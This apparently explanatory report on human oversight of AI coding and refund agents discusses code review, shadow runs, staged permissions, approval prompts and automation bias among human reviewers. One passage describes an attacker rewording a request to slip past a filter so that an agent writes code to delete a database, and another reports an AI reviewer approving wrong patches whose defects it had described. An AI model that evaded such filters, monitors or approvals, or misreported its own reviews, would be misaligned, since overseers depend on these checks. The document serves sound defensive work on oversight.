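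Models may also miss the same defect because none of them knows the relevant rule. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. Four models were also tested without a specification on five bugs that depended on specialised knowledge, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. Five functions are too few to establish a general detection rate. A human engineer who had never seen the refund policy might do no better, so human and AI reviewers both need the approved mapping.

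The agent that reviews the code should at least be separate from the one that wrote it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents that continued from their own faulty work failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time.

**Can agents spread knowledge?** Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and update the documentation whenever code changes. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study had summaries of the agent's work and could inspect every edit, yet they understood less than those who wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned improvements or defects, whereas people also discussed testing, helped each other understand the code and passed on knowledge. Monperrus accepts that teams could lose some of these conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead, but those also take staff time, which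 reduces the saving.

Monperrus calls the assurance from human review illusory, but he supports this with a 2015 paper that predates coding agents. The results from Dissanayake and colleagues partly support him, since participants missed most silent faults and were usually confident anyway. But the advanced programmers corrected more than half. A check that catches half of the faults in a payment tool can be worth doing, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the tool is safe.

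Agents write code faster than people can read it, so a company has to choose what people read. It can skip the reading where a better check exists. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to convert 56,448 lines of a chemistry program to a newer version of its programming language. The team required the new version to reproduce exactly the energies from the old program's standard tests, and nobody read the code line by line. Across 612 test runs, they found no relevant difference. People still approved each merge and any command with side effects.

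The retailer has no such reference for new refund tools, because its current system may apply some rules wrongly.

**Who is accountable?** One of Huang and colleagues' respondents reviews agents' code himself because he is responsible for what he delivers. Monperrus agrees that regulated code may need a named person who bears legal responsibility. But naming an approver does little good if that person had no realistic chance of finding the fault. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) distinguishes the generated code from the people responsible for prompting, validating, submitting and maintaining it. The retailer could name an owner for each tool who is responsible for its tests, permissions and repairs, whether or not that person reads every line.

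Monperrus's position is more moderate than the title of his paper suggests, because he would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Refund payments are high-risk, so by his criteria a person should still review the code that makes them. He and the developers who read all the code disagree mainly about routine code.

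### Choosing the code that an expert should read

The retailer can sort its code by what a fault could do. Four kinds need an expert.

| Kind of code | Refund example | What the engineer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The function that decides which orders the agent may open | A customer can reach only her own orders, even after her login expires |
| Money movement | Refunds, store credit and cancellations that trigger a refund | The amount and currency are right, and a repeated request does not pay twice |
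| Irreversible operations | Deleting a customer's record | The code checks every condition before it acts and keeps a log |
| Shared interfaces | The function that gives several tools the delivery date | Every tool expects the same date, time zone and treatment of blanks |

Shared interfaces belong on the list because of their fan-out, even if the function itself only reads a date.

The engineer can then proceed as follows.

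1. She lists what each tool is able to do, using its permissions and its calls to other systems. A tool's name and description may leave out a side effect.
2. She marks every function that falls into one of the four groups. If she is unsure about a function, she marks it.
3. She has the pipeline move the marked operations into a few small functions and removes the matching permissions from everything else. A fault in the code that writes messages then cannot issue a payment.
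4. She reads the marked functions at 100 to 200 lines an hour, with the mapping rows beside her. A security specialist reads the access control if she lacks that knowledge.
5. For the remaining code, she relies on tests and automatic review, and reads a random sample herself. She also reads the AI reviewer's findings when it approves the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect.
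6. If the sample contains a serious fault, she reads more of the code like it and reconsiders what she left unmarked.

Suppose 400 of the 3,000 lines fall into the four groups. Reading them at 150 lines an hour takes 2 hours and 40 minutes and costs about $267. Reading a sample of 260 of the other lines at 300 lines an hour adds about $87. The total is roughly $353, a little over a third of the $1,000 it would cost to read everything at the faster speed. The retailer accepts that most faults in the 2,340 unread lines will be missed unless the tests or the automatic review catch them.

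When the pipeline regenerates the code, the engineer rereads any marked function that has changed and repeats the permission check for every tool, because a new version may have gained an ability. If nobody has time to read even the 400 lines, the retailer should withhold the agent's permission to pay refunds. The agent can then draft them for staff to issue.

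## Checking behaviour in trials and approving live actions

The head of refunds can also judge what the finished agent does. Before release, she can decide some cases herself and compare her answers with the agent's. Once the agent is in use, she or her staff can answer its approval requests.

### Judging outcomes before release

The trial uses past returns and has four steps.

1. The retailer chooses the cases by risk. A set of 60 might hold 20 large refunds, 20 returns close to a limit in the policy, 10 with odd records such as a missing delivery date, and 10 routine returns picked at random.
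2. The head of refunds decides each case from the customer's message and the order record, and writes down the outcome and the amount. She does not see the agent's answer until she has finished.
3. She and an engineer compare the two sets of answers. A difference may mean that the agent is wrong, that she slipped, or that the policy allows both readings. In the last case, she has to clarify the specification.
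4. The retailer gives the agent more permissions if the results meet a standard that it set before the trial.

Hiding the agent's answer matters because seeing it affects how the reviewer reads the case. If she sees "refused, 34 days", she may check the subtraction without asking which date the count started from. At three minutes a case, the trial takes three hours and costs $300.

The comparison should also cover the steps the agent took, since it can pay the right amount after opening the wrong customer's record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting acceptance criteria for the agent's whole sequence of steps, or for its results over many runs, instead of for a single output. The retailer could run each high-risk case several times, because a language model may handle the same case differently each time.

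A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would still get all 60 randomly chosen cases right in about one trial out of 22. Cases chosen by risk can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, but they are more likely to expose serious errors.

### Comparing the new agent with the current one

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow runs, in which a new agent runs beside the current one while software blocks the new agent's side effects. For example, a new refund agent could look up orders, but the system would log its calls to the refund tool without executing them.

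The method is cheap because people read only the cases where the two agents disagree, as Amazon's staff do with warehouse alarms. Suppose the agents handle 1,000 returns and disagree on 3% of them. The head of refunds reads those 30 cases in 90 minutes, at a cost of $150. Reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours and cost $5,000.

But two agents can agree and both be wrong. The 1,000 returns might divide like this:

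| Result | Returns | Does she read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents right | 950 | No |
| Only the current agent wrong | 20 | Yes |
| Only the new agent wrong | 10 | Yes |
| Both wrong in the same way | 20 | No |

Even if she judges every case perfectly, she finds only 10 of the new agent's 30 errors, a detection rate of one third. She would correctly conclude that the new agent is better than the current one, but she would not learn that both refuse 20 customers who are entitled to a refund. Shared errors like these are likely if the retailer built both agents from the same ambiguous policy or connected them to the same wrong date field.

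She could also read a random 100 of the 970 agreements. That takes five hours, and the sample still has about a one in nine chance of containing none of the 20 errors. Choosing agreements by risk works better. If both agents count the 30 days from the order date, they will wrongly refuse returns that customers posted more than 30 days after ordering but within 30 days of delivery. She would find the problem by reading one such return. An engineer can mix these cases with the disagreements and hide both agents' answers, so that she doesn't know which cases the agents agreed on.

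A shadow run can also expose faults that tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tried out upgrades to agents of the kind that control robots. Isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected before activation, and shadow runs caught the other 40%. The isolated tests never revealed unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. A refund agent has different faults, so the 40% figure may not apply to it.

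Conversations are harder to shadow than single decisions. If the current agent asks a customer for a photo and the new one would have asked for the delivery date, the customer's reply doesn't address the new agent's question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) faces the same difficulty when it replays real conversations through an unreleased model. It generates only the model's next response, and it may not reproduce the state of the tools or how the user and model adapt to each other. Blocked payments cause a similar problem in the refund case. If the new agent would have paid $300 and the current one refused, the order record shows no refund, so the trial cannot test whether the new agent would count that $300 towards the limit.

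Automatic checks benefit from a shadow run too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's output for signs of fabricated content. On its first day in production, the software raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that was supposed to repeat. The team fixed the rule that day, and the software then ran for 26 days without another alarm. The trial let the team remove a false alarm that would have recurred daily, but 26 days without alarms do not show that the software catches real fabrication.

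### Widening permissions in stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places a shadow run after offline tests and before a limited release. It reserves full release until the team has tested its monitoring and its means of going back to the old version. For the refund agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Log the decision it would have made | Disagreements and selected agreements |
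| Draft | Prepare refunds and refusals for staff to send | Every draft |
| Limited release | Pay refunds up to $50 for 5% of customers | A large sample the next day, including refusals |
| Wider release | Pay refunds up to the $500 limit | A smaller sample, plus every request above the limit |

For limited releases, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting stopping criteria in advance. The retailer might decide to return the agent to drafting if a week's sample contains two wrong payments. It should set this limit before the release, because the refunds desk will find it harder to take the work back once staff have moved to other tasks.

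Zup, a Brazilian technology company, let developers choose how closely to supervise its internal coding agent. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. In approval mode, the agent reads files without asking, but a developer must confirm every file edit and system command. In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. The team saw developers begin in approval mode and switch to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. It later added a planning mode, in which a developer can change or reject the full plan before any step runs. Changes to the agent itself pass through development and staging environments before production.

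Pinto and colleagues offer these as observations and give no error rates for the two modes. Developers may become confident because the agent is reliable or because they haven't yet noticed its mistakes. They can also undo most bad edits, whereas a refunds desk cannot undo a payment. The retailer should therefore base each stage on measured results rather than on how comfortable its staff feel.

### Choosing which live actions wait for a person

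IBM's CUGA agent writes code to carry out office tasks. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system that scans this code before it runs. If the code calls a tool that the organisation has marked as sensitive, the system pauses the agent until a person approves.

In one demonstration, a user asks the agent CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and a filter blocks the request before it reaches the agent. An attacker then rewords the request and gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database. A scan of the code finds the delete call and pauses the agent. The scan works because it examines the code, so the wording of the request doesn't matter. But an organisation can configure the system to approve actions automatically, in which case no person reviews them during the pause.

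CUGA's success rate on 26 back-office tasks rose from 46% to 78% with five policies in place. Shlomov and colleagues credit the gain to policies that guide or restrict the agent by means other than approval requests, so the gain does not measure how well people judge those requests.

An organisation also has to decide which tools are sensitive. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, classify 85 tools in a system that chains of shops use to manage their operations:

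- 45 tools only read data.
- 24 write data within the caller's own area.
- 16 "commit", which means that their effects are irreversible or reach beyond that area, such as publishing content to every shop.

Twenty of the 85 tools require approval. The system also raises the risk of a call by one level if, for example, the call affects more than ten records or can't be undone, and lowers it by one level if the call affects a single record. A call that reaches the "high" level waits for a person.

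The retailer could not copy these factors unchanged, because none of them measures an amount of money. A $5,000 refund would score the same as a $5 refund, and two $300 refunds on one order would each count as a single record. The retailer would need to add the total refunded on the order as a factor.

When a call has to wait for approval, the system saves the tool and its arguments. Once a manager approves the call, the system runs exactly what it saved, so the refund amount can't change after approval. The agent can do other work in the meantime. The retailer should still check the order again before paying, in case a colleague refunded the customer while the request was waiting.

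In four weeks, the shops' agents made 1,247 calls that changed something, and the system raised the risk level unnecessarily on 23 of them. The rules therefore rarely interrupt people unnecessarily, but this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous calls went through without approval. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks on this kind of system. About 55% of tasks take a light path with no independent review, and 15% get every check.

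### What the approver needs to see

An approval request usually shows only the next action, so it can hide a violation that builds up over several steps, as with the two $300 refunds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look right.

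They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
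| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe actions, but they took longer and refused a few more safe ones. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. It is uncertain whether the single statement works better than the log, because the range of plausible differences includes zero. Half of the actions were unsafe, far more than staff at a refunds desk would see, so those staff may be less alert than the volunteers.

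A request that reads "Refund $300?" gives the manager no reason to hesitate over the second $300 coat. A better request would quote the $500 rule and state that this payment would bring the refunds on the order to $600. Software has to calculate that total, and it can fail. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to supply such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

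Requests to approve technical actions can be even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. The rise does not prove that people have become less careful, because the prompts may also have changed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

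A high approval rate can result from either careful or careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. One manager reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Another refuses 30 at random without reading any, and stops about one of the bad ones. Both approve 97%. To tell the two managers apart, the retailer has to know which requests were bad, so it must plant some bad requests or have someone re-examine a sample. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the prompts in a study, testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

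Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. But they may reject a plan just to adjust it, and plans may contain more to object to than single commands do, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention either.

Habits also change with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

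Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The data fit that reading but do not establish it, because experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more help, and the product's settings at the time started new users on manual approval. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

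Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. If a manager has approved 50 refunds in a row, the retailer should not conclude that the 51st needs no approval.

### Approving each action or checking the rule once

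The retailer can have a person approve each refund, or have the head of refunds check the rule behind the refunds before release.

| | Approving each action | Checking the rule once |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Recurs with every request | Recurs only when the rule or the system changes |
| What the person judges | One customer, with the facts of the day | All customers, without the details of any |
| What it tends to miss | Patterns across requests; actions the agent should have proposed | Situations that nobody foresaw |
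| Where it fits best | Rare or irreversible actions | Frequent, reversible actions |

In the best version that Hossain and colleagues tested, each approval took 33 seconds. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a month, approving them all at that speed takes about nine hours and costs $917. Checking the rule for three minutes costs $5. If only the 20 refunds above $500 need approval, the monthly total falls to 11 minutes, or about $18.

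The manager also gets no approval request when an agent counts from the wrong date and wrongly refuses a customer, because the agent proposes no payment. Only a review of the rule or of outcomes, including refusals, can find this error.

Checking the rule has weaknesses too. Salerno and colleagues report an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer unauthorized actions than either human approval or automatic review of each action. People writing a general rule have to imagine the situations it will apply to, whereas an approver can see the actual situation. The head of refunds starts from an established policy and can test it on past returns, so she may do better than Yan's participants, but some returns will still surprise her.

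Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, saying that such approvals add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits when its agents run with fewer interruptions. It has since made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

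Reversibility is a sensible basis for deciding which actions need a person's approval. In its automatic mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without a separate check, because users can review those edits through version control. The refund agent could likewise add a note to an order or create a return label without asking, and staff could read a sample later, but large payments should wait for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents appeared irreversible, although a model made that estimate and nearly half of the actions were software work. The share will be higher for an agent whose job is to pay refunds.

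Some approvals cover more than a single action but less than a general rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems in which a person approves a batch of related actions or a whole plan. For example, after a product recall, a manager could approve 200 identical refunds as one list, provided she can see the total and any order that differs from the rest.

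The answers can also improve the rule. If a manager keeps refusing refunds on opened headphones, the head of refunds should find out whether the policy excludes them. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people indicate whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. The manager could then mark the reason, and the head of refunds could correct the row in the mapping so that the manager doesn't have to refuse the same request every week.

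## Keeping reviewers from approving what they have not checked

Every review point depends on the reviewer checking the work before approving it. The manager who approves refunds and the head of refunds who approves mapping rows both see mostly correct items, often accompanied by an automated assessment.

In these conditions, automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an AI reviewer marks 5 of the 40 mapping rows as doubtful. If the head of refunds changes a correct row because the AI reviewer marked it, she makes a commission error. If she skims the other 35 rows and overlooks a wrong date field, she makes an omission error. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards, because the record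 shows an ordinary approval.

### The flight simulator experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

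The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave 6 instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A retailer that switched off its automatic checks to keep reviewers alert might therefore release more defects.

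A later experiment in the same report suggests why people follow bad advice. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. This time they read how reliable each source was before choosing, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing them. This supports a mapping layout that puts the policy's wording beside the software's condition, though the layout does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes studies in which people opened the information that contradicted the machine and still made the error.

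Reviews show that the problem extends beyond students and simulators. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced over-reliance to the way people divide limited attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies, mostly of software for clinical decisions, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in the studies they could pool.

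### Experts with wrong advice

The head of refunds knows her subject, so studies of experts matter more here. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

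The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate them.

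Experience seems to protect people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
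|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The run of correct suggestions at the start resembles a mapping with no errors on its first page. But the researchers invented the suggestions, and mistakes in a real product might be easier or harder to spot.

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they divide by a different number. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a model that reads lung tissue images. Pathologists made an error by adopting the model's wrong answer in 12 observations, or 0.2%. But only 120 of the 5,264 predictions displayed were wrong, so those 12 cases amount to 10% of the model's errors. A retailer should calculate its own rate as a share of the machine's errors, because a low overall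 rate may mean only that there were few errors for reviewers to catch.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot with real patients. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that physicians were not copying wholesale from the chatbot, but it does not show how often they caught its mistakes.

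### Conditions that make it worse

**Rare errors.** People miss a larger share of things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a rule takes more thought than scanning a picture, so these percentages don't apply to reviewing a mapping. But reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, since someone who has approved 200 correct rows has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

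Improving the pipeline can weaken the review. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that more accurate automation makes people more likely to rely on it when it fails. If a better model produces a mapping with one wrong row instead of five, the retailer should not assume that the head of refunds will still find 70% of the errors.

**Time pressure.** In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a measure taken from tissue images was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so they switched wrongly in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change this rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The comparison is only descriptive, because too few cases remained for a statistical test.

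**Fluent output.** A well-written justification could plausibly make a wrong mapping row more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. There is better evidence on citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought no source supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

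The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The finding is still directly relevant to the mapping, where every row quotes a clause. The quotation helps only if the head of refunds checks whether the clause supports the condition. A row that quotes "per order" beside a limit on each call looks well sourced, even though the clause does not support that limit.

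**Divided responsibility.** In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for an event made more errors of both kinds. In a mapping review, the head of refunds and the engineer may each assume that the other checked the date field. They can avoid this by agreeing on who judges which part of each row.

**Checks that take effort.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. The head of refunds can verify a row more easily if it shows the order record than if they have to open another system.

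### When adding a person helps

Even a reviewer who resists bad advice may add little if the machine is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

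| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the studies, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

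The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and their results varied widely. In most, people chose among fixed options after seeing the AI's choice, which is more like answering an approval request than drafting a specification. The results are a reason for the retailer to ask its head of refunds the questions she answers better than a model, such as what the policy means by "faulty". Asking her to double-check date arithmetic would probably add nothing, and she might overrule correct results.

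None of these experiments involved reviewing a specification or a mapping. Their results transfer unevenly to the work in a pipeline.

| Task in the experiment | Closest task in the pipeline | Why the rates may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Watching gauges while steering | Monitoring a live agent alongside other work | Someone reading an artefact can stop and concentrate |
| Searching images for rare objects | Scanning a long table for a wrong row | A row has a meaning that the reader can question |
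| Diagnosing a patient with advice at hand | Deciding past returns or approving live refunds | The physician's job was to treat the case, not to audit the advice |
| Checking an agent's code, as in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Code review | Participants had requested the code themselves |

The experiments agree that competent people sometimes accept errors they could have caught. They cannot supply a detection rate for the head of refunds.

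### Which remedies work

The evidence for having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer is mixed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. That group also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688, and the gap widened to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

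The AI in that trial scored close to 90% by itself, so following it helped. The trial does not show what would have happened if errors had been planted. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered first, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians can influence the AI. When clinicians answered first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the head of refunds types her decision into the same conversation as the agent, the agent may simply agree with her.

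Having the reviewer judge before she sees the agent's answer works better for measurement than for improving her judgment. In the trial on past returns, software compares her written decision with the agent's, so it detects a difference even if she would have deferred after seeing the agent's answer. If writing down the expected condition takes two minutes a row, it costs $133 for all 40 rows or $33 for the ten riskiest.

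**Explanations** have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm. Material that lets a reviewer test the answer, such as a customer's order record, helps her more than the model's explanation of why the answer is right.

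**Training and reminders.** Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. An hour of training may therefore help the head of refunds challenge an AI reviewer's objections, but she will still need another safeguard against problems it fails to flag.

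Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots who flew with computerised displays. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this association afterwards, and careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so a reviewer may sincerely report a check that she didn't make.

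Reviewers who are required to give reasons may only write phrases like "matches policy". The retailer could ask them for the result of a check instead. For the refund limit, the head of refunds would write what should happen when a customer returns a second $300 coat, and software would compare her answer with the row. *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job candidates with AI, supports focusing on the checking, since decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified.

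In the same experiment with 144 students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs made as many errors as people working alone. But the students in each pair shared one screen, only one of them could respond to events, and the other also had multiplication problems to solve. The result is a warning about two people looking at the same display together, but it provides little evidence about two people who read a mapping separately and submit separate lists. Having a second reviewer read the 40 rows separately costs another $133.

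The most encouraging trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal based on ratings from other models. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

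The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also gave physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong, beyond reminding them to be careful. If all three models misread the refund policy in the same way, the light would be green, and the head of refunds would have one more reason to approve the row.

**Smaller batches and rotation.** None of the trials above tested smaller batches or rotating reviewers. But vigilance tends to fall during long monitoring tasks, and code inspectors have long kept sessions under two hours, so splitting 40 rows into two sittings is a sensible precaution that adds little work. Rotation is harder to justify. It gives the head of refunds a rest, but her replacement may not know why the 30 days start at delivery.

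### Measuring a reviewer

No published detection rate will apply to the head of refunds, so the retailer has to measure hers by planting errors in the rows she reviews. Whoever alters the rows keeps a list of the changes. After the review, the retailer counts how many planted errors she found, restores the original rows and compares the files to confirm that no planted errors remain.

Suppose the retailer plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 12. Her detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A colleague who found 15 would have a rate of 75% and an interval from about 53% to 89%, so the test would not show that he is better. If she found 36 of 60 planted errors, her interval would narrow to about 47% to 71%.

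The interval allows only for chance. The estimate can also be wrong for other reasons:

- Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The best models are real errors from earlier mappings, including rows that someone deleted.
- Twenty errors in 40 rows would make half of the mapping wrong, and she would soon be on her guard. Two errors in each of ten mappings would be closer to ordinary work, though collecting the results could take a year.
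- A reviewer who rejects everything finds every error. The retailer should also count the correct rows that she questions.

The reviewer should know that the retailer plants errors, but not when or where. Secret tests would damage her trust if she discovered them, and if the retailer announced each test, the results would only show how she works when she expects a planted error.

The retailer can also estimate how many real defects remain without planting any. Two people read the same version separately, and someone compares their lists. The estimate is:

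> Total defects = (number the first reader found × number the second reader found) ÷ number both found

Suppose the head of refunds finds 12 defects, a colleague finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. She caught 6 of the colleague's 10, which suggests she catches about 60% of all defects. If her 12 are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together they found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

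The reasoning holds only if each reader is no more likely to find a defect the other found than one the other missed. Both must also read the same version, every item on the lists must be a real defect, and whoever compares the lists must recognise when two descriptions refer to the same defect. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. With 5 shared defects instead of 6, it becomes 24 defects in total, 7 of them unfound.

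When two readers have similar strengths, the formula underestimates how many defects remain. Suppose the two readers from the earlier example, who each find 95% of easy defects and 45% of hard ones, read a mapping with ten of each. On average, each finds 14 and they share about 11. The formula then gives an estimate of less than one remaining defect, when the true average is three. If one reader's easy defects are the other's hard ones, the formula overestimates instead, giving 3.5 remaining defects when the true average is about half a defect. The retailer should be suspicious of a low estimate from two colleagues on the same desk.

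### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

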